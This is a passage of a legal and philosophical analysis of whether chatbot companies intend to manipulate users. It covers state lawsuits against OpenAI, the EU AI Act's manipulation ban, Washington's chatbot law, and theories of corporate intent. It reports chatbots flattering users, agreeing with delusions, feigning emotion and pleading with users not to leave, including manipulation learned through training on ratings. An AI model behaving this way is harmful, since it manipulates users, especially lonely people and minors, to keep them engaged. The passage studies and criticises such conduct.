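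Iowa need not prove an intent to deceive to get an injunction against a false statement. Its law is more demanding when the state accuses a company of leaving out an important fact, because the state must then show that the company intended customers to rely on the omission. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that Iowa accuses OpenAI of failing to provide proper warnings, so the state's lawyers may have to prove this intent. It would be an intent to mislead customers about the product, which is different from an intent to manipulate them through what ChatGPT writes.

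### The states' suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They share lawyers, and long passages of their complaints are identical, according to Bernard and Hendrix. They mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. As examples of these false assurances, the states cite the company's largely abandoned non-profit status, an unfulfilled pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research, and the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app.

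The states cite ChatGPT's sycophancy and its imitation of emotion as evidence of manipulation. If sycophancy makes ChatGPT dangerous, then statements that ChatGPT was safe were false, regardless of where the sycophancy came from. If OpenAI wanted it, penalties are also easier to justify. But the states can win their cases without proving that OpenAI wanted the sycophancy, so a verdict against the company might leave the question of manipulation open.

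The strategy has worked before. According to Platformer, the eight states are following New Mexico's case against Meta, in which a jury imposed $375 million in penalties for telling the public that its platforms were safe for children when, New Mexico argued, Meta knew they weren't. A judge later added $567 million. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes Kentucky's complaint against Character.AI as a template for other states.

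The states suing OpenAI attribute more than one state of mind to it. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that they accuse the company of a "reckless pursuit of profit", while the headline of Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* (2026) quotes them calling its conduct "willful" and "reckless". Their evidence fits recklessness better than willfulness. Whistleblowers and people responsible for oversight inside the company have indicated that it should have known of the dangers, and the states say it kept releasing models without enough testing.

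Florida had sued first, on 1 June. In its complaint, the state accuses OpenAI of a "careless introduction" of ChatGPT and of acting "despite knowing the danger", and accuses Altman of "reckless and willful conduct". It says ChatGPT acts like a friend so that teenagers will use it more, and calls this feature reckless "at very best" and wilful at worst. According to ArcaMax, Florida also argues that OpenAI has a motive, because longer conversations give it more data and make users more likely to buy a subscription. That is plausible, although long conversations with free users also cost the company money.

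Florida has less evidence of purpose than this language suggests. Its lawyers quote Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist, who says chatbots are "designed to mimic emotional intimacy" with lines such as "I think we're soulmates". But she was discussing AI companions, and an outside expert can describe what a design does without knowing why OpenAI chose it. The lawyers also cite a survey in which 23% of teenagers who used chatbots said they had felt manipulated or pressured. This is a reason to take the harm seriously, but the teenagers were not describing ChatGPT alone and could not know OpenAI's motives.

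Florida's allegation that Altman has "personally chosen which ChatGPT features are greenlit" could matter more, though the state gives no source for it. If discovery confirms it, the state could investigate a named person's reasons, but it would still need evidence of what he expected each feature to do. The Florida Attorney General's announcement claims that OpenAI ignored repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company, which would support conscious disregard if the warnings reached Altman.

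One of Florida's ten claims, fraudulent misrepresentation, requires intent. The state must prove that OpenAI knew a statement was false and wanted people to rely on it. But most of what Florida wants does not depend on that claim. Its requests include orders to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe and from collecting children's data without parental consent, according to *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* by EPIC, a privacy group that supports the suit.

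Texas's lawsuit, filed on 23 October, treats the chatbot's own behaviour as the deception. The state alleges that ChatGPT "falsely represents itself as having human emotions" to earn users' trust and further engagement, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026). This allegation is closer to the complaint about manipulation than an argument over advertisements is. However, many users know that software has no feelings, and Texas may have to show that a reasonable person would be misled, or rely on younger and more vulnerable users.

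### OpenAI's response

OpenAI has answered the states mainly by describing its safeguards. In June, when 42 states were investigating the company, it pointed to its age prediction and its ban on advertising that targets children, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026). In August, it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stronger safeguards and parental controls. In October, it said it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that the states should work on policies for the whole industry and "not just one company".

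These statements address the charge that ChatGPT is unsafe more than the charge that OpenAI designed it to manipulate. They may still help OpenAI on the question of intent, because a company that adds break reminders gives up some use. In August 2025, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. That admission made later claims of concealment harder to prove, but it also gave the states a date by which OpenAI certainly knew of the problem.

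Platformer expects OpenAI to borrow Meta's arguments in court: that ChatGPT's replies are protected speech, that people who came to harm were already in crisis, and that the company has since added strong protections. None of these arguments addresses what OpenAI intended, and the company may never have to address it if it wins on free speech or causation.

Opsahl reports that Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, quoted Altman telling Politico that the world should "accept some bad things happening" for the benefits of the technology and people's freedom to use it. She replied that the attorneys general refused to accept that. The remark is evidence that Altman expects some harm, but it would support conscious disregard only with proof that he knew of a particular danger and failed to take reasonable precautions. He also said it in October 2026, long after the decisions about GPT-4o.

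### Punitive damages in California

Courts award punitive damages, on top of compensation, to punish a defendant and deter others. Section 3294 of California's Civil Code requires "clear and convincing evidence" of malice, oppression or fraud for them, a higher standard than "more likely than not".

Malice can mean that the defendant intended to injure the plaintiff, or it can mean "despicable conduct" carried on with "willful and conscious disregard" of other people's rights or safety. The Raine family could therefore prove malice by showing that somebody at OpenAI knew about a serious danger to users like Adam and went ahead anyway, if the jury found that conduct despicable. They would not need to prove that anyone wanted him to be hurt or to become dependent on ChatGPT. Fraud is narrower, since it requires an intentional deception or concealment meant to deprive someone of property or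 legal rights or otherwise injure them.

To win punitive damages from a company for an employee's conduct, the family must also prove that an officer, director or managing agent took part in it, approved it, or knew beforehand that the employee was unfit and kept him on regardless. California's Supreme Court has defined managing agents as people with substantial discretion over significant aspects of company policy, so a big salary or a title is not enough.

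This rule would matter a great deal in a case about HH. The staff who thought the model felt off may have understood the danger best, but their knowledge would not be enough if none of them set company policy. Altman is an officer, and he saw the strange emails from users in March 2025. Turley might count as a managing agent because he ran ChatGPT. A plaintiff would want to know whether, before the release, either man heard the tone team's complaint and recognised a danger in it.

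### Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans certain manipulative AI systems. The table explains the ban phrase by phrase.

| Words of the article | What a regulator must show | Whether intent is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| "subliminal techniques" or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" | The system uses at least one of them | Disputed, because of "purposefully" |
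| "with the objective, or the effect of" | Either an aim or a result | No, a result is enough |
| "materially distorting the behaviour" of a person or group | A substantial change in what people do | No |
| "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision" | People were noticeably less able to weigh the choice | No |
| "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken" | Without the technique, they would have decided differently | No |
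| "causes or is reasonably likely to cause" significant harm | Serious harm, or a real likelihood of it | No, according to the Act's recitals |

The European Commission's original 2021 proposal covered only subliminal techniques used "in order to" distort behaviour. The final wording dropped that purpose requirement but added "purposefully" elsewhere. It isn't obvious what anyone must have done purposefully if the effect of distorting behaviour is enough.

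On one view, regulators and courts must prove that a company chose a technique on purpose, but not that it wanted the results. A developer who instructs a chatbot to plead with users who try to leave would meet this standard even if he thought the pleading was harmless, while a company whose chatbot learned to plead from film scripts would not.

The Commission reads "purposefully" more broadly in its 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices. It treats a technique as purposefully manipulative if the technique is designed or objectively aims to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice. It also says the ban can apply when no human intended manipulation, for example when a system picks up manipulative techniques from its training data or learns to get good ratings from people by manipulating them. This describes HH fairly well, and the Commission's reading is close to Klenk's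 later view that a function can take the place of an intention.

A company could reply that the Commission's interpretation makes the word "purposefully" almost redundant. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the word means.

Under the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, a provider need not have intended to cause significant harm, and the ban extends to techniques that people notice but cannot resist. The recitals also indicate that regulators should be slow to assume an intention to distort behaviour when the distortion came from outside factors that the provider could not reasonably foresee or control. This suggests that regulators may infer intention when the effects were foreseeable, which is the reasoning Krook calls circular.

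Harm is probably a bigger obstacle than intent for a regulator. The Commission counts physical, psychological and financial harm, and considers how severe it is, how long it lasts, how easily people can recover and how vulnerable they are. Harm can also build up over time. Flattery may have distorted the decision of a user who came back to HH the next day because it had praised his cereal café, but coming back is not a significant harm. If he stopped taking his medication because the chatbot kept agreeing with his delusions, the harm would be serious enough, but the regulator would still have to show that he would have kept taking it without the flattery.

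Intent matters when the regulator sets the fine, which can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Authorities must consider whether the infringement was intentional or negligent, so a company that broke the ban without meaning to manipulate anyone could pay a smaller fine.

### Laws that describe the conduct

Some American legislators have tried to avoid arguments about purpose by listing what a chatbot may not do. An early version of California's Senate Bill 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent companion chatbots from giving rewards "at unpredictable intervals", as slot machines do, or from "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". Read literally, the second restriction could have covered almost any improvement that made people use the app more. Legislators removed the provision before the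 bill became law in October 2025.

The law that California did pass relies mostly on disclosure and safety procedures. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that they should take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. New York's law, in force since November 2025, also requires regular reminders that a companion isn't human and a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. These rules limit some effects of long conversations but don't ban the tactics that prolong them.

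California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill on the same day he signed SB 243. The bill would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain things, including prioritizing validation of a child's beliefs over accuracy or safety. The company's intentions would not have mattered. Newsom objected that such a broad rule might amount to a total ban on children using these products.

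Washington's House Bill 2225, passed in 2026 and due to take effect in January 2027, goes much further than SB 243. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop chatbots using "manipulative engagement techniques" on minors. The listed techniques include:

- prompting a user to return for emotional support or companionship
- "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use"
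- simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a user wants to leave
- encouraging a minor to keep secrets from parents or other trusted adults
- asking for purchases as a way to keep the relationship going.

The rule on leaving would cover the chatbot in the Harvard experiments that told people "Please don't leave, I need you!" An investigator could check for such pleas by repeating the researchers' audit. The message that kept people talking longest hinted at one more thing and contained no distress or guilt, so another part of the list would have to cover it.

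Praise is harder to judge because of the words "designed to". If an operator trained its chatbot on ratings and the chatbot learned to praise users excessively, the operator could say that nobody had designed the praise for any purpose. A court might still judge the praise by its evident purpose, as the Commission does with "purposefully". The requirement to take reasonable measures reduces this problem, because an operator that never checked for excessive praise would have trouble showing that it had tried to prevent it.

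### Whether effects are enough

Rules based on effects have a large practical advantage, because regulators can often enforce them without seeing a company's internal records. The Harvard researchers, for example, didn't need a subpoena to measure how often five companion apps pressured people to stay. Few people would expect a food inspector to prove that a cook meant to poison customers before closing a kitchen.

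Deciding which effects to forbid is difficult. People return more often to a better chatbot, but also to a more manipulative one, so a ban on raising retention would cover both. The terms legislators use to separate the two, such as "manipulative" or "designed to foster emotional attachment", raise the question of purpose again. A list of specific acts is clearer, but a company can switch to a tactic that isn't on it.

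Punishment is also hard to justify by effects alone. Suppose two companies' chatbots plead with lonely users to stay. One company had not noticed, while the other had measured the extra minutes users stayed, read complaints from users who felt trapped, and kept the pleading. Both should stop, and both may owe compensation, but fining them equally would ignore the difference in blame. Equal fines would also give companies less reason to respond quickly when they discover a problem, as OpenAI did when it withdrew HH.

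A chatbot's effects are a good basis for ordering a company to change it, and often for awarding compensation, but severe penalties should depend on at least conscious disregard. Florida's definition of "wilful" is too loose for severe penalties because it treats a company that should have known of a danger the same as one that knew. California's punitive damages rule is better on this point, but it could excuse a company if the people who understood a danger did not set policy. The records that 42 states have subpoenaed from OpenAI may show to what extent this was the case with ChatGPT.

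## Whether a company's goals count as its intentions

Even if the attorneys general obtain every record they have requested from OpenAI, the company could object that it has no mind and so cannot intend anything. It could also object that aiming to retain users is not the same as aiming to manipulate them. Any company that works on retention could make the same objections.

### Whether a company can intend anything

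Beginning in 1979, the philosopher Peter French argued that companies have intentions of their own because they have internal decision structures. Each structure consists of an organisation chart, which shows who answers to whom, and rules for when a choice by people in the company counts as the company's. For example, a rule might require that a majority of the board agree or that the choice fit established policy.

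The invented company released version B of its chatbot because one percentage point more users came back. Perhaps the analyst reported the figures because it was her job, the tester passed the model because he wanted to go home, and the head of product approved the release with her bonus in mind. French would look past these motives to the company's policy of releasing whichever version retained more users, and would conclude that the company released B intentionally, to retain users. But the policy doesn't mention flattery, so his argument implies that the company intended to influence people, but not that it intended to do so by manipulative means.

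French's account also has trouble explaining how a company can break its own rules. If a company's choices count as its own only when they fit its policies, a company whose charter forbids crime could never commit one. OpenAI's published rules prohibited sycophancy, but its approval process passed HH, and it is unclear whether French should treat the rules or the approval as the company's intention.

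Christian List and Philip Pettit base their argument for group minds on how groups reach judgments. In Pettit's example, retold in Futility Closet's *The Discursive Dilemma* (2016), three employees must decide whether to give up some pay for a safety measure. Each will vote for it only if she thinks that the danger is serious, that the measure would work and that she can bear the loss.

| Employee | Is the danger serious? | Would the measure work? | Is the loss bearable? | Give up the pay? |
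|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Second | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Third | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

They unanimously reject the proposal if they vote on it directly, but if they vote on the three questions and follow the answers, they adopt a sacrifice that none of them supports.

*Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit, 2003) also discusses a court of three judges. A man must get a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if someone forced him to confess. One judge accepts only the complaint about evidence, another accepts only the complaint about the confession, and the third accepts neither. Two of the three therefore favour a retrial, but each complaint fails by two votes to one. If the court votes on the complaints separately, it refuses a retrial that most of its judges favour.

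List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule that gives members equal weight and treats every question alike can guarantee complete and consistent answers, whatever the members believe. To stay consistent, a group must sometimes adopt a view that most of its members reject. List and Pettit conclude that we have to treat such a group as an agent with its own views to make sense of what it does.

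A company could in theory adopt flattery this way. Suppose three managers vote on three statements: B flatters people, the flattery brings them back, and the company should keep whatever brings them back. Each manager rejects a different statement, so none of them wants to keep the flattery for the purpose of bringing people back. But each statement passes by two votes to one, and together they commit the company to keeping the flattery for that purpose. In practice, product teams seldom vote like this, and a manager with the authority to approve a release can decide without a vote.

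Sceptics reply that only individuals have intentions, and that members who understand a voting procedure can steer it. If the first employee, who doubts that the safety measure would work, also votes that the danger isn't serious, the majority rejects that claim and the pay cut fails, so the "group's view" is the result of one person's tactic. Manuel Velasquez, one of French's critics, argued that an agent is responsible for an act only if it formed the intention and carried it out with its own body. A company has no body, so the intentions behind its acts belong to the employees who perform them. Thomas Donaldson objected that intentions would not be enough for moral responsibility anyway, since a cat intends to catch a mouse.

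In a dissertation on French and these critics, Axeman raises the possibility that people who blame a company are pressing it to accept legal responsibility and pay compensation, rather than describing its mind.

The sceptics' view would change the chatbot cases less than it might seem. If only individuals can intend, an accusation against OpenAI or Luka becomes an accusation against whoever chose the feature, and much the same records would prove it. The disagreement matters most when no single person had the guilty state of mind. American courts have faced this situation in cases about what companies know.

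### Adding up what employees know

The best-known of these cases is *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), decided by the First Circuit, a federal appeals court. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer, James McDonough, handed a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and left with more than $10,000 in cash. Banks had to report cash withdrawals above that amount, and wilfully failing to do so was a crime. The bank did not report any of these withdrawals until May 1985.

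The trial judge told the jury to treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of what its employees knew at work. If three employees each knew a different part of the reporting rule, "the bank knows them all". The jury convicted the bank but acquitted McDonough and two former head tellers. The appeals court upheld the conviction. It reasoned that large companies divide knowledge among their departments, and that a company cannot plead innocence on the ground that no single employee had all the information.

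The prosecutors also had to prove that the bank acted wilfully. The judge let them do this by showing either that an employee had acted wilfully or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. A witness testified that one head teller had deliberately left a withdrawal unreported because McDonough was "a good customer". The prosecutors therefore had evidence of a particular person's wrongful choice, even though the jury acquitted her of the separate charge against her.

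At a chatbot company, one employee might know that B flatters people, another might know that more people return to B, and a third might have read that lonely people tend to use chatbots most. The law professor Diamantis points out in *Getting Comfortable with Collective Knowledge* that merely adding these up gives the company three separate facts. For the company to know that flattery is bringing lonely people back, somebody would have to draw that conclusion. Courts that use the collective knowledge doctrine do attribute such conclusions to companies, but they have no obvious place to stop, since infinitely many conclusions follow from any set of facts.

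Diamantis suggests asking how much it would have cost the company to bring the facts together for one employee, and whether similar companies have systems for doing so. Many chatbot companies would do badly by this standard, because reading a sample of conversations costs little and one of OpenAI's rivals had a test for sycophancy years before HH.

Other critics would drop the doctrine. The D.C. Circuit (2010), another federal appeals court, rejected it in a civil fraud case against SAIC, a contractor that had promised the US nuclear regulator advice free from conflicts of interest. SAIC was also working for companies involved in recycling radioactive material. The trial judge had told jurors to combine all the employees' knowledge. The appeals court threw out the fraud verdict because a jury following that instruction could find the company liable for fraud when it had only been negligent,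 for example because honest employees had failed to communicate. It added that a company whose structure keeps it from learning the truth may still be guilty of deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard.

Elliott, in *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, would keep the doctrine but use it to show that a company had the information it needed and no adequate system for acting on it, rather than to prove that the company had a mental state. This approach fits a company that carefully counts return visits but has no test for flattery. However, it criticises how the company is organised, which is far from showing that the company wanted to flatter anyone.

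Employees' intentions are also much harder to combine than their knowledge. The law firm Coblentz describes sufficient knowledge as a question of quantity and sufficient intent as one of quality. If three employees each know a different third of a secret, they know all of it together, but their innocent aims don't combine into a guilty one.

American criminal courts have generally agreed that a company acts wilfully only if a particular employee does, according to Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael's *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026). When prosecutors charged the utility company PG&E with wilfully breaking pipeline safety rules, they told the grand jury that it could consider the actions of all the employees together. The judge let the indictment stand, but told the trial jury that it could find the company wilful only if a particular employee had acted wilfully.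 Nyquist and colleagues add that in 2025 Justice Department officials said prosecutors should generally pursue a company only if they could also charge an individual. The suits against chatbot companies are civil, but anyone who wants to prove a company's purpose will probably still have to identify a person who had that purpose.

### What a retention goal includes

Suppose investigators find that person, and she is the invented company's head of product. They still have to work out what she intended when she released B. They can use Michael Bratman's account of intention, which separates what someone plans from what she merely wants or expects.

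Bratman (1984) argues in *Two Faces of Intention* that intentions are parts of plans. He can rationally want both to play basketball today and to finish a paper, even when he knows he can't do both, but he can't rationally intend to do both. Once he intends to finish the paper, he has to rule out basketball and work out how to get the writing done.

Bratman (1987) used this theory to distinguish the effects people intend from those they only expect. The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* credits him with the now popular example of two bomber pilots. One kills civilians to break the enemy's morale. The other destroys a weapons factory, knowing that this will kill just as many civilians nearby. The deaths are part of the first pilot's plan but not the second's, because if the civilians fled, the first would need another way to break morale, while the second could still bomb the factory.

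Antony Duff, a philosopher of criminal law, gives a similar test in his chapter *Intention, Foresight and Responsibility* (1990). An intended effect is at least part of a person's reason for acting, so the action at least partly fails if that effect does not happen, whereas a side effect makes no difference to its success. By this test, a chatbot company intended to manipulate its users only if its plan would have at least partly failed had they stayed for good reasons alone.

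The head of product would have been just as pleased if the extra thousand people had come back to B because it was quicker and funnier. She could have reached her retention target without flattery, so the flattery was not part of her plan. She hadn't even foreseen it when she approved the release. This is a good defence, and it covers most of what companies do to improve retention.

The failure test can also excuse too much. A burglar who breaks a window would have been happy to find the door unlocked, and a swindler would be happy if his victim simply gave him the money, but the burglar still intends to break the window and the swindler still intends to deceive. To be useful, the test has to cover the means a person chose as well as her final goal. The burglar chose to break the window to get in, so if he breaks it and still can't get in, that step has failed. The head of product had not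 chosen flattery as a step towards anything, so she passes this stricter version too, at least on the day of the release.

Her defence depends on what she knew. Duff, in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, explains that people act intentionally only under some descriptions of what they do. A visitor who rings a doorbell on purpose may wake a baby without meaning to, because he didn't know one was asleep inside. Suppose he finds out, and rings again the next day because he has noticed that the parents come to the door faster when the baby cries. He is now using the crying to get them to the door.

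### Keeping a feature after learning how it works

A company can do the same with a feature it never planned. Suppose the employee who noticed B's flattery persuades the engineers to build a third version, C, which is as quick, funny and capable as B but tells people when their essays are weak. They test it on another 100,000 people, and 41,200 come back the next day, compared with 42,000 for B and 41,000 for A. The flattery therefore seems to account for about 800 of the 1,000 extra people who returned to B. Among ten million users, switching from B to C would mean 80,000 fewer people returning the next day.

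If the head of product reads these results and keeps B for the sake of the 80,000, she can no longer call the flattery a side effect. It is now her means of getting the result she wants, and if it stopped bringing people back, she would lose her reason for preferring B to C. This is the best reply to the companies' defence because it doesn't depend on anyone having planned the flattery at the start. A critic would have to prove that she knew how the feature worked, had an alternative, and kept the feature to retain users.

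To intend to manipulate its users, a company must know that its chatbot flatters them or makes them feel guilty, and must also know, or at least believe, that this keeps them using it. For example, a companion-app company that has read only the Harvard study of goodbye messages can't be said to know that guilt makes its chatbot's pleas work, since guilt did not explain why people in the experiments stayed.

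The alternative matters because flattery may come with something a company has good reason to want, such as the gains in ability that led OpenAI to settle for GG when it withdrew HH. The invented company does not have this excuse, because C is as capable as B. A critic does not need to show that the alternative would have kept as many users, because the accusation is that the company refused to give some of them up.

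Her reason for keeping the feature is the hardest thing to prove. She might keep B because C costs more to run, because customers asked for B, or because nobody got round to replacing it. Bratman's example of the pilots suggests a test. Suppose a later update accidentally makes B less flattering, and fewer people return. If the team works to restore the flattery, then flattery is part of its plan, but it probably isn't if the team tries to win people back with faster replies instead.

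She could also say that people enjoy the praise and she kept it for their sake. An investigator should then ask whether she would have kept it if it had pleased people just as much but brought none of them back. If she knows the essays are weak and keeps the praise so that their writers will return, she is influencing them through a belief she thinks is false, and even Noggle would call that manipulation.

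The Bank of New England case is a rough parallel. On 7 August 1984, investigators told the bank that McDonough's withdrawals were reportable. The bank still had time to report the latest one, from 31 July, but did not. The First Circuit allowed the jury to treat the bank's conduct after the warning as evidence of its earlier state of mind. This inference would be weaker for a chatbot company. The bank had a specific legal duty to file reports, whereas keeping a flattering chatbot may not break any rule, and the company may have learned how the chatbot works only after releasing it. Keeping the feature is good evidence of what the company intends from then on, but it does not change what the company intended at release.

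Like any test of intent, this one gives companies a reason to avoid finding out, in this case by never building version C. The Bank of New England jury instructions and the D.C. Circuit's decision partly address this by treating deliberate avoidance of the truth as blameworthy in itself. Such avoidance would usually support a finding of conscious disregard, but not of purpose.

Large companies can also divide the three elements among their staff. An analyst may know why B retains more people, while the head of product approves it after seeing only the total. If only individuals can have intentions, neither of them has chosen flattery as a means. French could say that the company has chosen it, provided that its procedure gave the decision-makers the analyst's finding and its policy was to keep whatever retained the most users. If the analyst never shared the finding, even French would struggle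 to call it part of the company's reason.

### The chairman who did not care

The head of product might also know about the flattery and not care about it either way. Perhaps she keeps B because it is cheaper than C. On the failure test, the flattery is then a side effect. But a well-known experiment suggests that many people would still say she flattered her users intentionally.

Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, gave each of 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two short stories, chosen at random. In one, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. The other story is almost identical, except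 that the programme helps the environment.

Of those who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of those who read about the benefit said he had helped it intentionally. His attitude was the same in both stories, and his plan to make money would have succeeded without either effect.

Knobe then tried a military story on 42 people to check whether his earlier result was specific to companies or pollution. A lieutenant orders soldiers to a hilltop and says he cares only about capturing it. When the order sent the soldiers into enemy fire, 77% said he had put them there intentionally. When it took them out of the line of fire, 30% said he had done so intentionally. Across the two experiments, people gave the harmful characters an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame and the helpful ones 1.4 for praise. The more blame or praise someone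 gave, the more likely they were to call the effect intentional.

Philosophers disagree about what these answers show. Knobe (2003) concluded in *Intentional action in folk psychology*, after four further experiments, that judgments of good and bad are part of the ordinary concept of intentional action. Fred Adams and Annie Steadman accepted that people talk this way but doubted that their usage reflects the concept. People may say "intentionally" mainly to blame the chairman, because "he didn't do it intentionally" sounds like an excuse.

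The pattern is fairly robust. *The Knobe Effect*, a review of the early research, lists replications with different stories, cultures and age groups. But McGuire (2014) argues that the pattern may arise only because the studies ask about imaginary cases, and that people may not use the word this way about real events. If he is right, Knobe's figures are a poor guide to how a jury would judge a real company.

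Bratman's theory lets us accept the answers without changing what we say about the chairman's mind. He imagines playing two video games at once, one with each hand, and trying to hit a target in each while knowing that the games are linked so that he can't hit both. If he hits one through skill, he hits it intentionally. But Bratman argues that he can't have intended to hit it, because he would then have had to intend to hit the other too, and it would be irrational to intend both. On this view, people can do something intentionally without having intended it, and concern about responsibility can influence which acts we call intentional. The chairman may therefore have harmed the environment intentionally even though he never intended to.

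The same distinction would apply to the head of product who keeps B because it is cheap. If a lawyer said that the head of product had intentionally flattered users, that might be correct in ordinary English, but it would not follow that she had intended to flatter them, much less that she had used flattery to keep them. If the answers come from a bias towards blame, jurors who have just heard how a teenager died may also find intention in what was really a mistake.

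Knobe's results don't apply to a company that did not know what its chatbot was doing, because in his experiment the vice-president warns the chairman before the chairman decides. The results also suggest that if a companion app made lonely people happier while its owners cared only about retention, most people would probably deny that the owners had helped those users intentionally.
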